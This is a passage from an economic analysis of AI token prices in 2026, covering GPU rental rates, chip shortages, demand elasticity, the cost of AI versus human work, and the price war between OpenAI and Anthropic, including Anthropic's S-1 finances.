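Efficiency gains probably do not explain all of the autumn's fall in token prices. The B200's rent rose 48% from late August while Anthropic's average token price fell 49%, according to Ornn data in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026), an article from the news agency Cailianshe reposted on a Chinese investors' forum. To keep the same percentage margin at those prices, a seller would have needed 2.9 times as many tokens from each chip-hour within three months. The two gains that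 OpenAI measured in its own serving software amount to an increase of about 1.4 times.

Caching explains some of the gap, because it lowers both the average price of a token and the cost of producing it. Long contracts also protect AI companies from the latest GPU rents. SemiAnalysis found some customers renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had signed two or three years earlier. The rest of the gap would have to come from margin, though only the companies know how much.

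### What kept chips scarce

Demand grew quickly in early 2026 as more people used AI agents and tools that generate images and video. SemiAnalysis estimates that AI tools were worth five to ten times what customers paid for them, so rents could rise a long way before many customers stopped using the tools. The firm's own staff use the tools heavily, which may bias its estimate, but the shortage of computing capacity to rent also suggests that demand was strong.

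Supply could not keep up with demand, and the shortage moved from one part to another. Tunguz dates the shortage of AI chips to 2023, of memory and flash storage to 2024 and 2025, of ordinary processors to late 2025, and of hard disks to 2026. He says that data-centre buildings also became more expensive, and that each shortage left the cost of building AI capacity higher.

When memory prices rose, server makers raised their own prices by more than their costs had gone up, according to SemiAnalysis, and some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned new clusters because the expected return had shrunk. Capacity was also tight on TSMC's most advanced production lines, which make the processors. The chips also need advanced packaging, which joins each processor to its stacks of memory, and only a few plants can do it.

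Buildings and power take the longest to add. By spring, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. SemiAnalysis also found higher prices for gas turbines and for space in data centres. Phillips expects costs to rise further because of higher borrowing costs and political opposition to data-centre construction, which was an issue in the November elections.

The shortage even raised the value of old chips. Nvidia announced the A100 in 2020, but Ornn found that customers were renting 90% of listed A100s in September 2026, up from 74% in March. The chip's rent rose 20%, although cloud companies offered 13% more A100s. Ornn also calculates that the A100 produces tokens from gpt-oss-120b more cheaply than the newer H100, though the two results come from different test setups.

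### Price rises and usage limits

Several companies charged more or restricted use in the spring of 2026, mostly without changing a list price. In April, Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use OpenClaw, an outside AI agent tool, under their flat monthly fee and began charging for that use by the token. *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding tool, who wrote that "capacity is a resource we manage thoughtfully". Because the company has a limited number of chips, it cannot sell the hours they spend serving heavy subscribers to customers who pay by the token.

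On 1 June GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, switched from charging per request to charging per token, and some users' monthly bills rose more than tenfold. If their usage stayed the same, they had previously been paying less than a tenth of the new price.

Tightening a usage limit also raises the price of a token. A subscriber who pays $200 a month and uses the full allowance of 400 million tokens pays $0.50 per million. If the company halves the allowance, the subscriber pays $1 per million, but an index of list prices does not change.

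Cloud companies had even more power over their customers. They asked for larger advance payments and longer contracts, and some of the largest stopped renting out single servers. On Amazon's cloud, customers competed to rent B200s at $14 an hour each in the spot market, where prices change with demand.

Token prices fell steeply from the summer onwards, so the spring changes did not set a lasting floor. The changes mainly ended the subsidy that the heaviest users received from light users and investors, and that subsidy is unlikely to return while chips are scarce.

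### Why a floor per token is not a floor per task

All three floors apply to an hour of chip time. Suppose a B200 rents for $8.92 an hour and makes 13.6 million tokens in that time. A task that takes a million tokens costs $0.66. A year later, better software doubles the chip's output, and a new model finishes the task in 200,000 tokens. The task then costs under $0.07, about a tenth as much, although the rent is the same.

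Aluminium and solar modules have less room than AI to cut their inputs. Chemistry sets a minimum amount of electricity for each kilogram of aluminium, and a solar cell needs some metal to carry its current. The minimum amount of computing for a legal summary or a working piece of code is unknown, but the amounts used today are probably far above it. Epoch AI gives the example of a software job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it. At Epoch AI's fastest estimate of the decline in cost, tenfold a year, the same job would cost $500 two years later.

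The savings from smaller models and shorter outputs have limits. Epoch AI expects that models below a certain size will be too small for general agent work, however well developers train them. A model can shorten its reasoning much more easily than its answer, because a program that is 100,000 tokens long takes about that many tokens to write, however capable the model is. On short exam questions, shortening the reasoning further may save little, because GPT-5.6 Luna already answered them with at most 67 output tokens.

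### Laws against selling below cost

A government could also impose a price floor, as China has tried to do for solar products. China's Price Law, in force since 1998, already bans selling goods or services below cost to drive out rivals. European Union law presumes that a dominant company is abusing its position if it sells below average variable cost. American courts also require evidence that the seller could later raise prices enough to recover its losses. No regulator anywhere was known to have applied such a rule to AI inference by the end of 2025, and it is uncertain whether any has done so in 2026.

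A regulator would first have to choose which cost to use. Suppose a company sells tokens from gpt-oss-120b at $0.10 per million and keeps its B200s fully busy. If it owns the chips, the price covers its full cost. If it rents them at December's rate, it loses $0.11 on every million tokens. The same price could therefore be lawful for one seller and unlawful for its rival. Solar regulators have an easier job, since factories buy similar materials and sell a standard product. Even so, the solar industry needed a common accounting standard before it could define a price below cost.

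### Slower falls or more of the same

The rental market for AI chips showed signs of cooling in November 2026. 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026) reports that SpaceX, which rents Nvidia chips to AI companies, cut its prices for small Blackwell clusters by up to 35%. Cailianshe's article says the price fell from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, close to what SpaceX charges large customers such as Anthropic and Google. Anthropic also chose not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, an older chip. SpaceX is offering these for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, below the market price of $6.53. By late November, Ornn's B200 index was 9% below its peak earlier that month.

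One reason was a new American rule that stops Chinese companies from using advanced chips in data centres in Southeast Asia, which frees that capacity for other customers. Сизов quotes the head of a small cloud company who estimates that about one gigawatt could return to the market, too little for a serious glut. At 2.1 kilowatts each, that is about 480,000 chips. *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) cites JPMorgan's estimate of 16.3 million AI chips shipped in 2026, so the returning chips would be about 3% of a year's supply, although many of the chips in JPMorgan's count are smaller than Nvidia's. An Ornn executive described the drop in on-demand rents after the rule as a one-off. Elon Musk, who has an obvious interest because he runs SpaceX, which rents out GPUs, replied that small deployments were getting cheaper while tightly connected clusters were getting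 more expensive (EconoTimes, *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises*, 2026).

The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of unsold servers. Server rents can be high despite such a surplus if buildings and power are now the bottleneck, because a server can't produce tokens without them. In that case, more chips would do little to lower rents until data centres caught up. JPMorgan expects shipments to grow to 23.3 million chips in 2027.

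If the shortage ended, a fall in rents from $8.92 to the full cost of about $3 would cut the cost of a token by two thirds without any engineering progress. A glut could push rents even lower, as it did solar prices. Ornn's forward prices from August imply that the B200's rent in the fourth and fifth years of a contract would be about 31% of August's one-month price. Analysts produced those figures and nobody has to trade at them, but they also suggest that rents could fall a long way.

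Token prices may fall more slowly, partly because AI companies have probably already given up some of their margins and partly because of financing. Bonds of CoreWeave, a large chip rental company, fell to record lows in November, and the finance arm of the server maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise said it would not lend to specialist AI cloud start-ups. A drop in lending now means that fewer data centres will be built later. The research firm Gartner estimates that AI companies would need close to $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2029 to pay for the data centres under construction and planned. If investors lost patience, sellers that depend on their money would have to charge more.

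These pressures mostly affect the price of a token, and only until supply catches up. Token prices for an unchanged model could well stop falling, or rise, in 2027 if rents stay near $9. The cost of a given task will probably keep falling, because new models still need fewer tokens and engineers are still getting more tokens from each chip. But the 13-fold annual decline that Emberson and Roodman measured would be hard to sustain without another round of margin cuts or a sharp fall in rents.

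## What cheaper tokens do to the amount of AI in use

When tokens get cheaper, people use more of them, but they do not necessarily spend more. Among American businesses, use has recently grown just fast enough to offset the fall in price. Lower prices explain only part of the growth in use since 2024, because models also became good enough for new kinds of work. Further growth depends on how many chips companies install and how often a person has to check or redo what the models produce.

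### Quantity and spending

A common equation for demand is

Q = A × p^(−e)

Q is the quantity that customers buy, p is the price, and e is the price elasticity, as in the aluminium example. A covers everything else that affects demand, such as the number of customers and what the models can do. Total spending S is price times quantity:

S = p × Q = A × p^(1−e)

The table shows what happens when the price halves and A stays the same.

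| Elasticity | Quantity | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% more | 29% less |
| 1 | 100% more | No change |
| 1.5 | 183% more | 41% more |

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that coal consumption soared after James Watt's steam engine made coal use more efficient (Fortune, 2026). An elasticity of demand (e) above 1 explains this effect, known as the Jevons paradox. Suppose a new engine does twice as much work with each tonne of coal. The fuel for a given amount of work then costs half as much, so customers want 2^e times as much work, which takes 2^(e−1) times as much coal. Coal use rises by 41% at an elasticity of 1.5 and falls by 29% at 0.5.

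In AI, tokens correspond to the engine's work and chip time to the coal. Token use rises after a price cut at any elasticity above zero, though many people cite Jevons whenever this happens. The stronger claims, that more efficient software increases the demand for chips and that cheaper tokens increase total spending, require an elasticity above 1. Phillips makes a similar point about 2026, when use surged and spending slowed.

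### Estimates from OpenRouter

The lowest published estimate of the price elasticity of AI use is 0.05 to 0.07. It comes from *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), which analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of use on OpenRouter and found, comparing models with one another, that a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. If the whole market responded that weakly, halving every price would raise use by 4% or 5% and cut spending almost in half.

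A comparison across models cannot show how the whole market responds to lower prices, because the expensive models are mostly the better ones. A $10 model that sells as many tokens as a $1 model because programmers trust it more might still lose most of its customers if it charged $20. A seller that cuts its price alone can also take customers from rivals, but when all sellers cut prices, total use rises only if customers find more to do with AI.

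In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) looked for signs of such new use when companies released models in early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took customers from the previous Sonnet but had no visible effect on other companies' models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was cheap and fast, quickly overtook every model Fradkin compared it with in use, and use of those models did not fall. This suggests a cheap model can expand the market, although a large app joining OpenRouter in the same weeks would have produced the same pattern.

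Between January and April 2025, use of OpenRouter rose from about 50 billion tokens a day to over 250 billion, while revenue rose from about $85,000 a day to over $200,000. Revenue per million tokens therefore fell from roughly $1.70 to $0.80. Fradkin valued all tokens at April prices, so the drop came from customers choosing cheaper models, not from price cuts. He left the price elasticity of demand an open question, since measuring it requires price changes within the same model.

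In a later working paper, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues give a preliminary estimate of short-run elasticity just above 1 and see limited scope for a Jevons effect. At an elasticity of 1.1, halving the price raises spending by only 7%. The long-run elasticity is probably higher, because companies need time to build products around a cheap model.

### Flat spending at American businesses

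Ramp's payment data show a similar pattern. In August and September 2026, its business customers used more tokens while their spending on tokens stayed flat, for the first time, according to Phillips. Kharazian reports that in October spending on tokens grew by 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic, while the average price per token fell 21% in a month. Customers must therefore have bought about 27% to 29% more tokens, which would imply an elasticity between 1.0 and 1.1.

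That figure probably overstates the response to price alone. More businesses adopted AI in October, and models improved, so use would have grown somewhat even at constant prices. Some of the fall in the average price came from customers choosing cheaper models. The figure also covers only one month.

Fixed budgets are a likely reason for flat spending. A company that spends $1 million a year on tokens whatever the price buys a trillion tokens at $1 per million and two trillion at $0.50, so its elasticity is 1. *Revenge of the AI bubble* (Axios, 2026) reports that Uber used up its annual budget for Anthropic's coding tool in four months and then capped employees' use. Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, found it hard to connect the growing bill with better features for customers.

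Before companies set such caps, tokens were free to employees. Some companies encouraged use for its own sake. Amazon closed an internal ranking of token use after staff ran pointless tasks to climb it. Some of the growth in tokens in 2025 and early 2026 was therefore waste, and cutting it lowers use without much loss. The consulting firm Bain surveyed 951 large companies and found that AI had saved them much less than they projected, though most still planned to spend more.

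Before spending levelled off, businesses' average monthly spending on tokens rose 13-fold between January 2025 and January 2026, according to Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* (2026). Weekly use on OpenRouter grew about 19-fold in roughly a year, to just under 6 trillion tokens, according to *Jevons or Bust* by a16z, a venture capital firm whose staff helped to write the OpenRouter study. The average price paid on OpenRouter has fallen by about 17% a year. If price alone had caused the growth, the elasticity would have to be about 16, which is not believable. Most of the growth must have come from A in the demand equation, as models became useful for new work.

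Agents are the main example. A typical agent job uses 96,000 tokens before it produces an answer, according to SemiAnalysis data cited by the journalist Derek Thompson. Many of those tokens are the same text sent again at each step, so growth in token counts overstates how much more work AI is doing.

AI use is also uneven across firms. In October the median firm among Ramp's customers spent $16.32 per employee on AI, while the median firm in the top 1% spent about $10,200. If ordinary firms closed even a small part of that gap, total use would multiply. But Kharazian finds that spending outside technology, finance and technical services is growing slowly.

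The trend among the heaviest users is less clear. Kharazian said in November that they were slowing their spending the most, but the monthly figures fluctuate. Spending per employee in the top 1% fell 9.7% in August, by Ramp's first estimate, and rose 9% in October.

Customer service is the clearest example of a new use. Its share of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Kharazian expects customer service teams to choose fast, cheap models, so lower prices may have created this demand. Engineering teams still accounted for 72% of the assigned spending, but they spent less than in the summer.

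Consumers respond differently because many use a free version or pay a flat monthly fee. Another question costs them nothing until they reach a usage limit, so cheaper tokens matter mainly if sellers raise the limit. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates the consumer surplus from generative AI in the United States at $172 billion a year by early 2026. Consumer surplus is the value users get beyond what they pay, which spending data leave out.

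### Token volumes in China

By mid-2026, China was using more than 140 trillion tokens a day, about 1,000 times as many as in 2024, according to Hale's *'Today, the token economy is emerging'* (2026). That is about 100,000 tokens a day per person, roughly what one typical agent job uses.

These tokens bring in little money. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives annual revenue figures for six leading Chinese AI companies that add up to about $11 billion. If all of that came from token use in China, it would average about $0.22 per million tokens. The real figure could be higher or lower, because the companies also sell abroad, other firms serve some of the tokens, and many Chinese users pay nothing. Either way, token use can rise 1,000-fold while spending rises much less.

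### Solar modules and lab-grown diamonds sold more too

Sales of solar modules and lab-grown diamonds also rose greatly as their prices fell. The last column of the table gives the log change in quantity divided by the log change in price. This ratio would equal the elasticity only if price alone had affected demand.

| Good | Price compared | Period | Change in price | Change in quantity | Apparent elasticity |
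|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar modules | Module price per watt | 1976–2025 | −26% per doubling of total output | Doubling | 2.3 |
| Lab-grown diamonds | Retail price of a one-carat stone | 2020–2025 | −74% | 12 times | 1.8 |
| Tokens bought by Ramp's customers | Average price paid | October 2026 | −21% | +27% to +29% | 1.0–1.1 |
| Tokens on OpenRouter | Average price paid | About a year | −17% | 19 times | 16 |

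Such a ratio is weak evidence of how much lower prices increase sales. The solar figure comes from reversing the experience curve, which describes how prices fall as production grows, and government subsidies also increased sales. The diamond figure includes purchases by shoppers who had never heard of lab-grown stones in 2020, as well as stones that are still in stock.

Solar also shows that a low price may not be enough to keep sales growing. Module prices were near record lows in 2025, yet manufacturers shipped 706 gigawatts, almost the same as the 703 they shipped the year before. Chinese installations then fell by more than half in the first nine months of 2026. A module is useful only with land, a grid connection and a buyer for the electricity, and cheaper modules do not provide any of these.

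When diamonds got cheaper, couples spent most of the savings on larger stones, much as a company with a fixed AI budget buys more tokens when prices fall. But a couple needs only one ring, and a stone can only get so large, while a company has no obvious limit on how many tokens it can use.

### How many agents the chips could run

While chips are scarce, total use can grow only as fast as the number of tokens the chips can produce. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing therefore produced about 1.8 times as many agent tokens as a year earlier. Even so, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* found in May 2026 that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply. Under those conditions, a price cut by one seller shifts customers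 between sellers but adds little to total use.

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate how far the supply of AI agents could grow, counting each session of a model working without a break as one agent. High-bandwidth memory limits the production of AI chips, so they started with the amount that makers expect to ship from 2025 to 2027. They calculated how many Nvidia GB300 chips, or equivalents, that memory could supply, and multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run at once.

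The result is 30 to 170 million simultaneous agents using frontier models, or about 1.9 billion using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper open-weight model. An agent can work all 168 hours of the week, 4.2 times as long as a person with a 40-hour job. The frontier agents could therefore work the hours of 140 to 720 million full-time employees, and the DeepSeek agents could work the hours of 8 billion. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

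These figures measure hours, and an hour of an agent's work may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's. Data centres may also open later than planned. Epoch AI estimated in an earlier article that OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 7 million digital workers, but warned that this did not mean 7 million people would lose their jobs, because people can do many tasks that AI can't.

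Li and Bye call demand the key uncertainty. If only a fifth of the computing power served paying customers at October's list prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. If leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. To sell all that capacity for $1 trillion, companies would have to charge 62% to 81% less than those list prices. Such a fall is plausible, since the average price paid by Ramp's customers fell by about half in eight months of 2026.

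### What AI work costs compared with human work

Li and Bye's revenue estimate also implies a price for an agent's time. Epoch's range for Claude Fable 5 is 30 to 60 million agents, the same twofold spread as the revenue estimate. If the low and high ends of the two ranges correspond, a fifth of those agents would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year, or about $50 for each hour an agent runs. At list prices, a frontier agent would cost about as much per hour as a skilled employee in a rich country, though it may finish far more in that hour.

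Some companies already spend as much on AI as on people. The median firm in Ramp's top 1% spends $10,200 a month on AI for each employee, or about $122,000 a year. Thompson reports that several firms each spent tens of millions of dollars on agents, in many cases more than they spent on the engineers whom some people expected AI to replace. These costs are hard to compare because the engineers may have produced much more with the agents than they could have alone.

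For a single task, what matters is the cost of a result that someone can use. Suppose a person would charge h for the task. The tokens for one attempt cost c, checking the result costs k, and the AI succeeds with probability s. If the check catches every failure and a person then does the task from scratch, the expected cost is

c + k + (1 − s) × h

The company saves money by trying AI first only if c + k is less than s × h. The table shows this calculation for a task that costs $100 when a person does it. The 40% success rate is close to Claude Fable 5.2's score on the Remote Labor Index of freelance projects. The other numbers are illustrative.

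| Case | Tokens | Checking | Success rate | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $10 | $20 | 40% | $90 |
| Tokens 90% cheaper | $1 | $20 | 40% | $81 |
| Success rate doubles | $10 | $20 | 80% | $50 |
| Both, and checking costs half as much | $1 | $10 | 80% | $31 |

Cutting the token price by 90% saves $9, while doubling the success rate saves $40. At the starting success rate, the cost would still be at least $80 even if tokens were free. For tasks like this, better models will increase the use of AI much more than cheaper ones will. Cheap tokens matter most for tasks that are easy to check and have a high success rate, or that nobody would have paid a person to do. They can also raise the success rate, since a company can afford to run several attempts and choose the best.

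Failures and the need to check output still seriously limit how much AI is used. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee (*Our latest work*, 2026).

Businesses also still use AI mostly during working hours. If agents ran around the clock, about 14% of weekly tokens would fall on a Sunday. In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Stevens (2026) reports that the Sunday share among Ramp's customers fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as for card purchases. Stevens and Kharazian conclude that employees start and supervise most AI use. The pattern doesn't rule out automation, since an automated support system would also use fewer tokens on Sundays if fewer customers wrote in, but it suggests that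 agents rarely work through the weekend on their own.

If an agent runs only during its supervisor's 40-hour week, the 30 to 170 million frontier agents would work the same hours as 30 to 170 million full-time employees, less than a quarter of the original estimate of how many workers' hours the chips could supply. Users in other time zones could fill some of the idle hours.

### Mined diamonds and wages

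Lab-grown diamonds, a cheap substitute for mined ones, probably caused about half of the fall in the price of ordinary mined engagement stones, but much less of the fall for the largest stones, where fewer buyers switched to lab-grown ones. By analogy, AI should lower pay most for work it does well, while pay for work it does badly should stay steady or even rise.

The comparison is weaker for most jobs than for diamonds. A lab-grown stone replaces a whole mined stone, but AI usually replaces only some of the tasks in a job, which can increase demand for the remaining tasks. Suppose an accountant's report costs $1,000 in human work, and AI takes over half of that work for $50. The report now costs $550. If the elasticity of demand for reports is 1.5, customers buy 2.45 times as many, and total human work rises by 23% even though each report needs half as much. At an elasticity of 0.5, human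 work falls by a third. At about 1.16, it stays the same.

Employment data so far are compatible with the more hopeful case. *Does AI eliminate jobs?* (Kharazian, 2026) matched Ramp's spending records with workforce data for more than 21,000 American firms and found that employment, including entry-level jobs, rose by about 10% at firms that adopted AI. Fortune also reports that the number of jobs in call centres and radiology has grown despite automation. But firms that expect to grow may be more likely to buy AI, and a growing firm may take business from rivals that then cut staff. Kharazian's finding is therefore weak evidence about total employment, and it does not cover wages.

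Labor supply also adjusts differently. When mined diamonds became cheaper, miners cut output, which helped prices recover slightly. Workers cannot stop working and wait for their pay to recover. Many would move to other occupations, which would put pressure on wages in jobs that AI cannot do.

Freelance work is most like the diamond market, because the buyer pays for a finished piece and can compare it with what AI produces. A translator who charges by the page may have to lower their price as soon as clients can get an acceptable draft from a model. An employee who spends a tenth of the week translating is more likely to use the model and spend the saved hours on something else.

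## Competition among AI companies as prices fall

Customers gain from cheaper tokens, but AI developers have to recover their costs from those falling prices. A developer pays for a model before it sells any tokens, and it can charge much more than the cost of serving them only while buyers prefer its model to the alternatives. In September 2026, that period was sometimes less than a month.

### Recovering the cost of a model

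Suppose a company spends $1 billion developing a model and sells it for an average of $2 per million tokens. Part of the price covers the cost of serving the tokens, and the rest, the margin, goes towards recovering the $1 billion. The table shows how many tokens the company must sell to recover it all. The last two columns give the daily sales it needs if a rival releases an equally good model after six months or after three.

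| Margin over serving cost | Earned per million tokens | Tokens needed | Per day, rival after six months | Per day, rival after three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | $1.50 | 667 trillion | 3.7 trillion | 7.3 trillion |
| 50% | $1.00 | 1,000 trillion | 5.5 trillion | 11 trillion |
| 25% | $0.50 | 2,000 trillion | 11 trillion | 22 trillion |

For scale, all of China used about 140 trillion tokens a day in mid-2026. Once the rival's model is on sale, competition pushes the price towards the cost of serving, as it did for the two lamp factories. Later sales earn almost nothing above that cost, so the company loses whatever part of the $1 billion it has not yet recovered.

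Price cuts before that point also reduce profit by more than their size suggests. At a 50% margin, a company that charges $2 per million tokens spends $1 to serve them. If it cuts its price by a quarter, to $1.50, its gross profit per token halves, and it has to sell twice as many tokens to earn the same total. At a price elasticity of 1, close to the estimates for American businesses, customers would buy only a third more.

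The rival may also have spent much less on training. *China’s AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals* (Li, 2026) reports that leading Chinese models may cost about a tenth as much to train. A company that spent $100 million on training and earns $0.50 per million tokens recovers its money after selling 200 trillion tokens, less than a third of the number the original developer needs to sell at a 75% margin.

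Real models lose their customers gradually. Zhang and colleagues found that frontier models' share of revenue on OpenRouter halved roughly every twelve weeks. At that pace, in a market of constant size, a model's lifetime sales equal about 17 weeks of sales at the launch rate. If the market doubles every 24 weeks, the model's sales halve only every 24 weeks, and its lifetime sales equal about 35 weeks at the launch rate.

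Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, model the decision to train from the company's side. The price at which it can sell t tokens from a model of quality q is

p = ω × f(q) − δ × t

Here ω × f(q) is the most any buyer would pay for a token, an amount that rises with quality, and δ sets how fast the price must fall to sell more. Hao and Merrill assume that the company has no rivals. Its most profitable price is then halfway between ω × f(q) and its serving cost c.

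A rival changes that result. Suppose the rival has the same serving cost, sells at that cost and offers a model of lower quality q2. Buyers will pay the better company extra only for the difference in quality, so its price can be at most

c + ω × (f(q) − f(q2))

When an AI company has a rival, its premium over serving cost depends on how far its model is ahead, however good the model is. For example, if the buyer willing to pay the most values the company's tokens at $21 per million and serving costs $1, it charges $11 when it has no rival. If a rival's tokens are worth $17 to the same buyer, the company can charge at most $5. When the rival catches up, the price falls to $1.

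Hao and Merrill find that companies now spend more on training than would maximise profit even for a company without rivals, unless buyers value each further improvement almost as much as the previous one. Competition makes this spending harder to recover, but it also gives companies a reason to continue, because a company that stops improving its models loses its lead.

### The price war of 2026

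By June 2026, OpenAI was considering steep cuts to its token prices to win back business customers from Anthropic and to cut prices before Anthropic did, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in *OpenAI could cut ChatGPT prices to win you over from Claude* (Bonggolto, 2026). At the end of July, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%. Eleven days later, Anthropic made permanent the temporary launch price of Claude Sonnet 5, its mid-range model. OpenAI then cut the price of GPT-5.6 Sol. On 22 September, the two companies released cheaper models within hours of each other.

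Each company also undercut its own flagship within a month of releasing it. The table uses the prices per million input and output tokens in Woolf's timeline.

| Flagship | Released | Price | Cheaper model of similar quality | Released | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | $10 / $50 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | $4 / $20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | $10 / $50 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | $2 / $10 |

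Anthropic's customers could thus get roughly the same quality for 60% less after three weeks, and OpenAI's could get it for 80% less in under four weeks. Anthropic itself describes Opus 5.5 as similar in quality, while the judgement for GPT-6.1 Sol is Woolf's, from using both models. The differences may be larger on some tasks. Flagship prices fell much less. Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40, 20% less than its predecessor, Fable 5.1.

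*What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reports that both companies say they are passing on savings from more efficient models and software. Kharazian told Nolan that the price war was reducing the companies' ability to profit. Both explanations can be right, because a company with close rivals has to give customers most of the savings that it could otherwise keep.

Many customers can switch easily, and Woolf thinks little protects any developer from its rivals. Customers responded to new releases in the third quarter of 2026, although the evidence comes mostly from growth rates. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slower growth to users' dislike of several Opus models and to the quality of GPT-6 Astra. Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* (2026) also says OpenAI was gaining ground.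 Microsoft cancelled subscriptions to Anthropic's coding tool.

Still, 47% in three months is fast growth, and the slowdown may also reflect tighter budgets and summer holidays. Anthropic also kept many customers at a higher price. Roytburg reports that Ramp's customers paid Anthropic an average of $0.90 per million tokens in early September, against $0.48 at OpenAI, and that Anthropic's average had been nearly double OpenAI's all year. Part of that gap could come from a different mix of models and cached text, but a gap that large would be unlikely to last if buyers saw the two companies' tokens as interchangeable.

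### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic had to publish its finances before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. It filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the document American regulators require, on 26 October and added third-quarter results a week later. The figures below come from press reports on the two filings.

| | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
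| Computing and infrastructure | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of computing | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating profit or loss | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

The price war caused little of the operating loss. Anthropic attributes the loss mainly to two other items, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). It spent $5.0 billion on computing rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts, and recorded a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without the charge, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The adjusted margin in the table excludes the charge and share-based pay.

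*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and contract discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. That is only 3% or 4% of the quarter's revenue, but the price war will probably cost more, because Opus 5.5 went on sale nine days before the quarter ended and its lower price had hardly begun to affect revenue.

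Rising costs were the larger problem. Revenue grew by $5.4 billion from one quarter to the next and computing costs by $4.3 billion, so each extra dollar of revenue came with about 80 cents of extra computing costs. Some of that computing was for training, while gross margin counts only the cost of serving customers, so the research firm Sacra warns against reading the ratio of revenue to computing costs as a gross margin.

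The ratio does set a lower limit on Anthropic's margin over computing costs. If Anthropic had used all its computing to serve customers, that margin would have been 52% in the second quarter and 42% in the third. It used some for training, so the true margins were higher. PitchBook (2026) estimated a gross margin of 44% for the second quarter. That implies $6.5 billion of serving costs, more than the entire computing bill, so the estimate was too low unless Anthropic has large serving costs besides computing, such as fees to the cloud companies that resell its models.

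These accounts count against the view of Phillips that AI companies' costs exceed what they can charge. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue exceeded its whole computing bill, training included, by 72%. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026. (Its net loss of $23.3 billion in the third quarter came almost entirely from the rising value of notes that convert into its shares.)

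Anthropic's future obligations are much riskier. The company has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026) puts the amount due within twelve months at $69.8 billion, slightly more than four times third-quarter revenue. About $214 billion of the total is in contracts that Anthropic could end or that depend on conditions that may not be met. The company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, more than twice the amount due in the first year.

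The long contracts would give Anthropic a reason to keep selling tokens at a loss in a slump. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calculates that about $441 billion of the commitments in the first filing were non-cancellable, so the company pays whether or not it uses the chips. A company that rents by the hour stops renting when tokens sell for less than the rent. A company with a fixed contract owes the rent anyway, so unless it can sublet the chips, selling tokens at almost any price is better than leaving the chips idle. Solar manufacturers kept running their lines at a loss for a similar reason. Anthropic's contracts will lower its costs if demand keeps growing, but they would deepen a price war if demand stalled.

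Large customers add to the pressure on prices because they can demand discounts. By the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic over the previous year, up from 950 a year earlier, and about 250 had spent more than $10 million. The company also reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much in total. This accounts for customers who left, but spending has grown so fast that the figure would be high even if many had left.

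Epoch AI's *Publications* page reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic's computing spending has been growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Few companies can keep up with this growth, which affects how many will still be developing frontier models in a few years.

### How developers of free models earn money

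Open-weight models limit what companies with closed models can charge for the same performance, because any host can offer open-weight models at little more than the cost of chip time. In late 2025, Aubakirova and colleagues described a share of roughly 30% of OpenRouter's tokens as an equilibrium for open-weight models, but by November 2026 their share was 73%.

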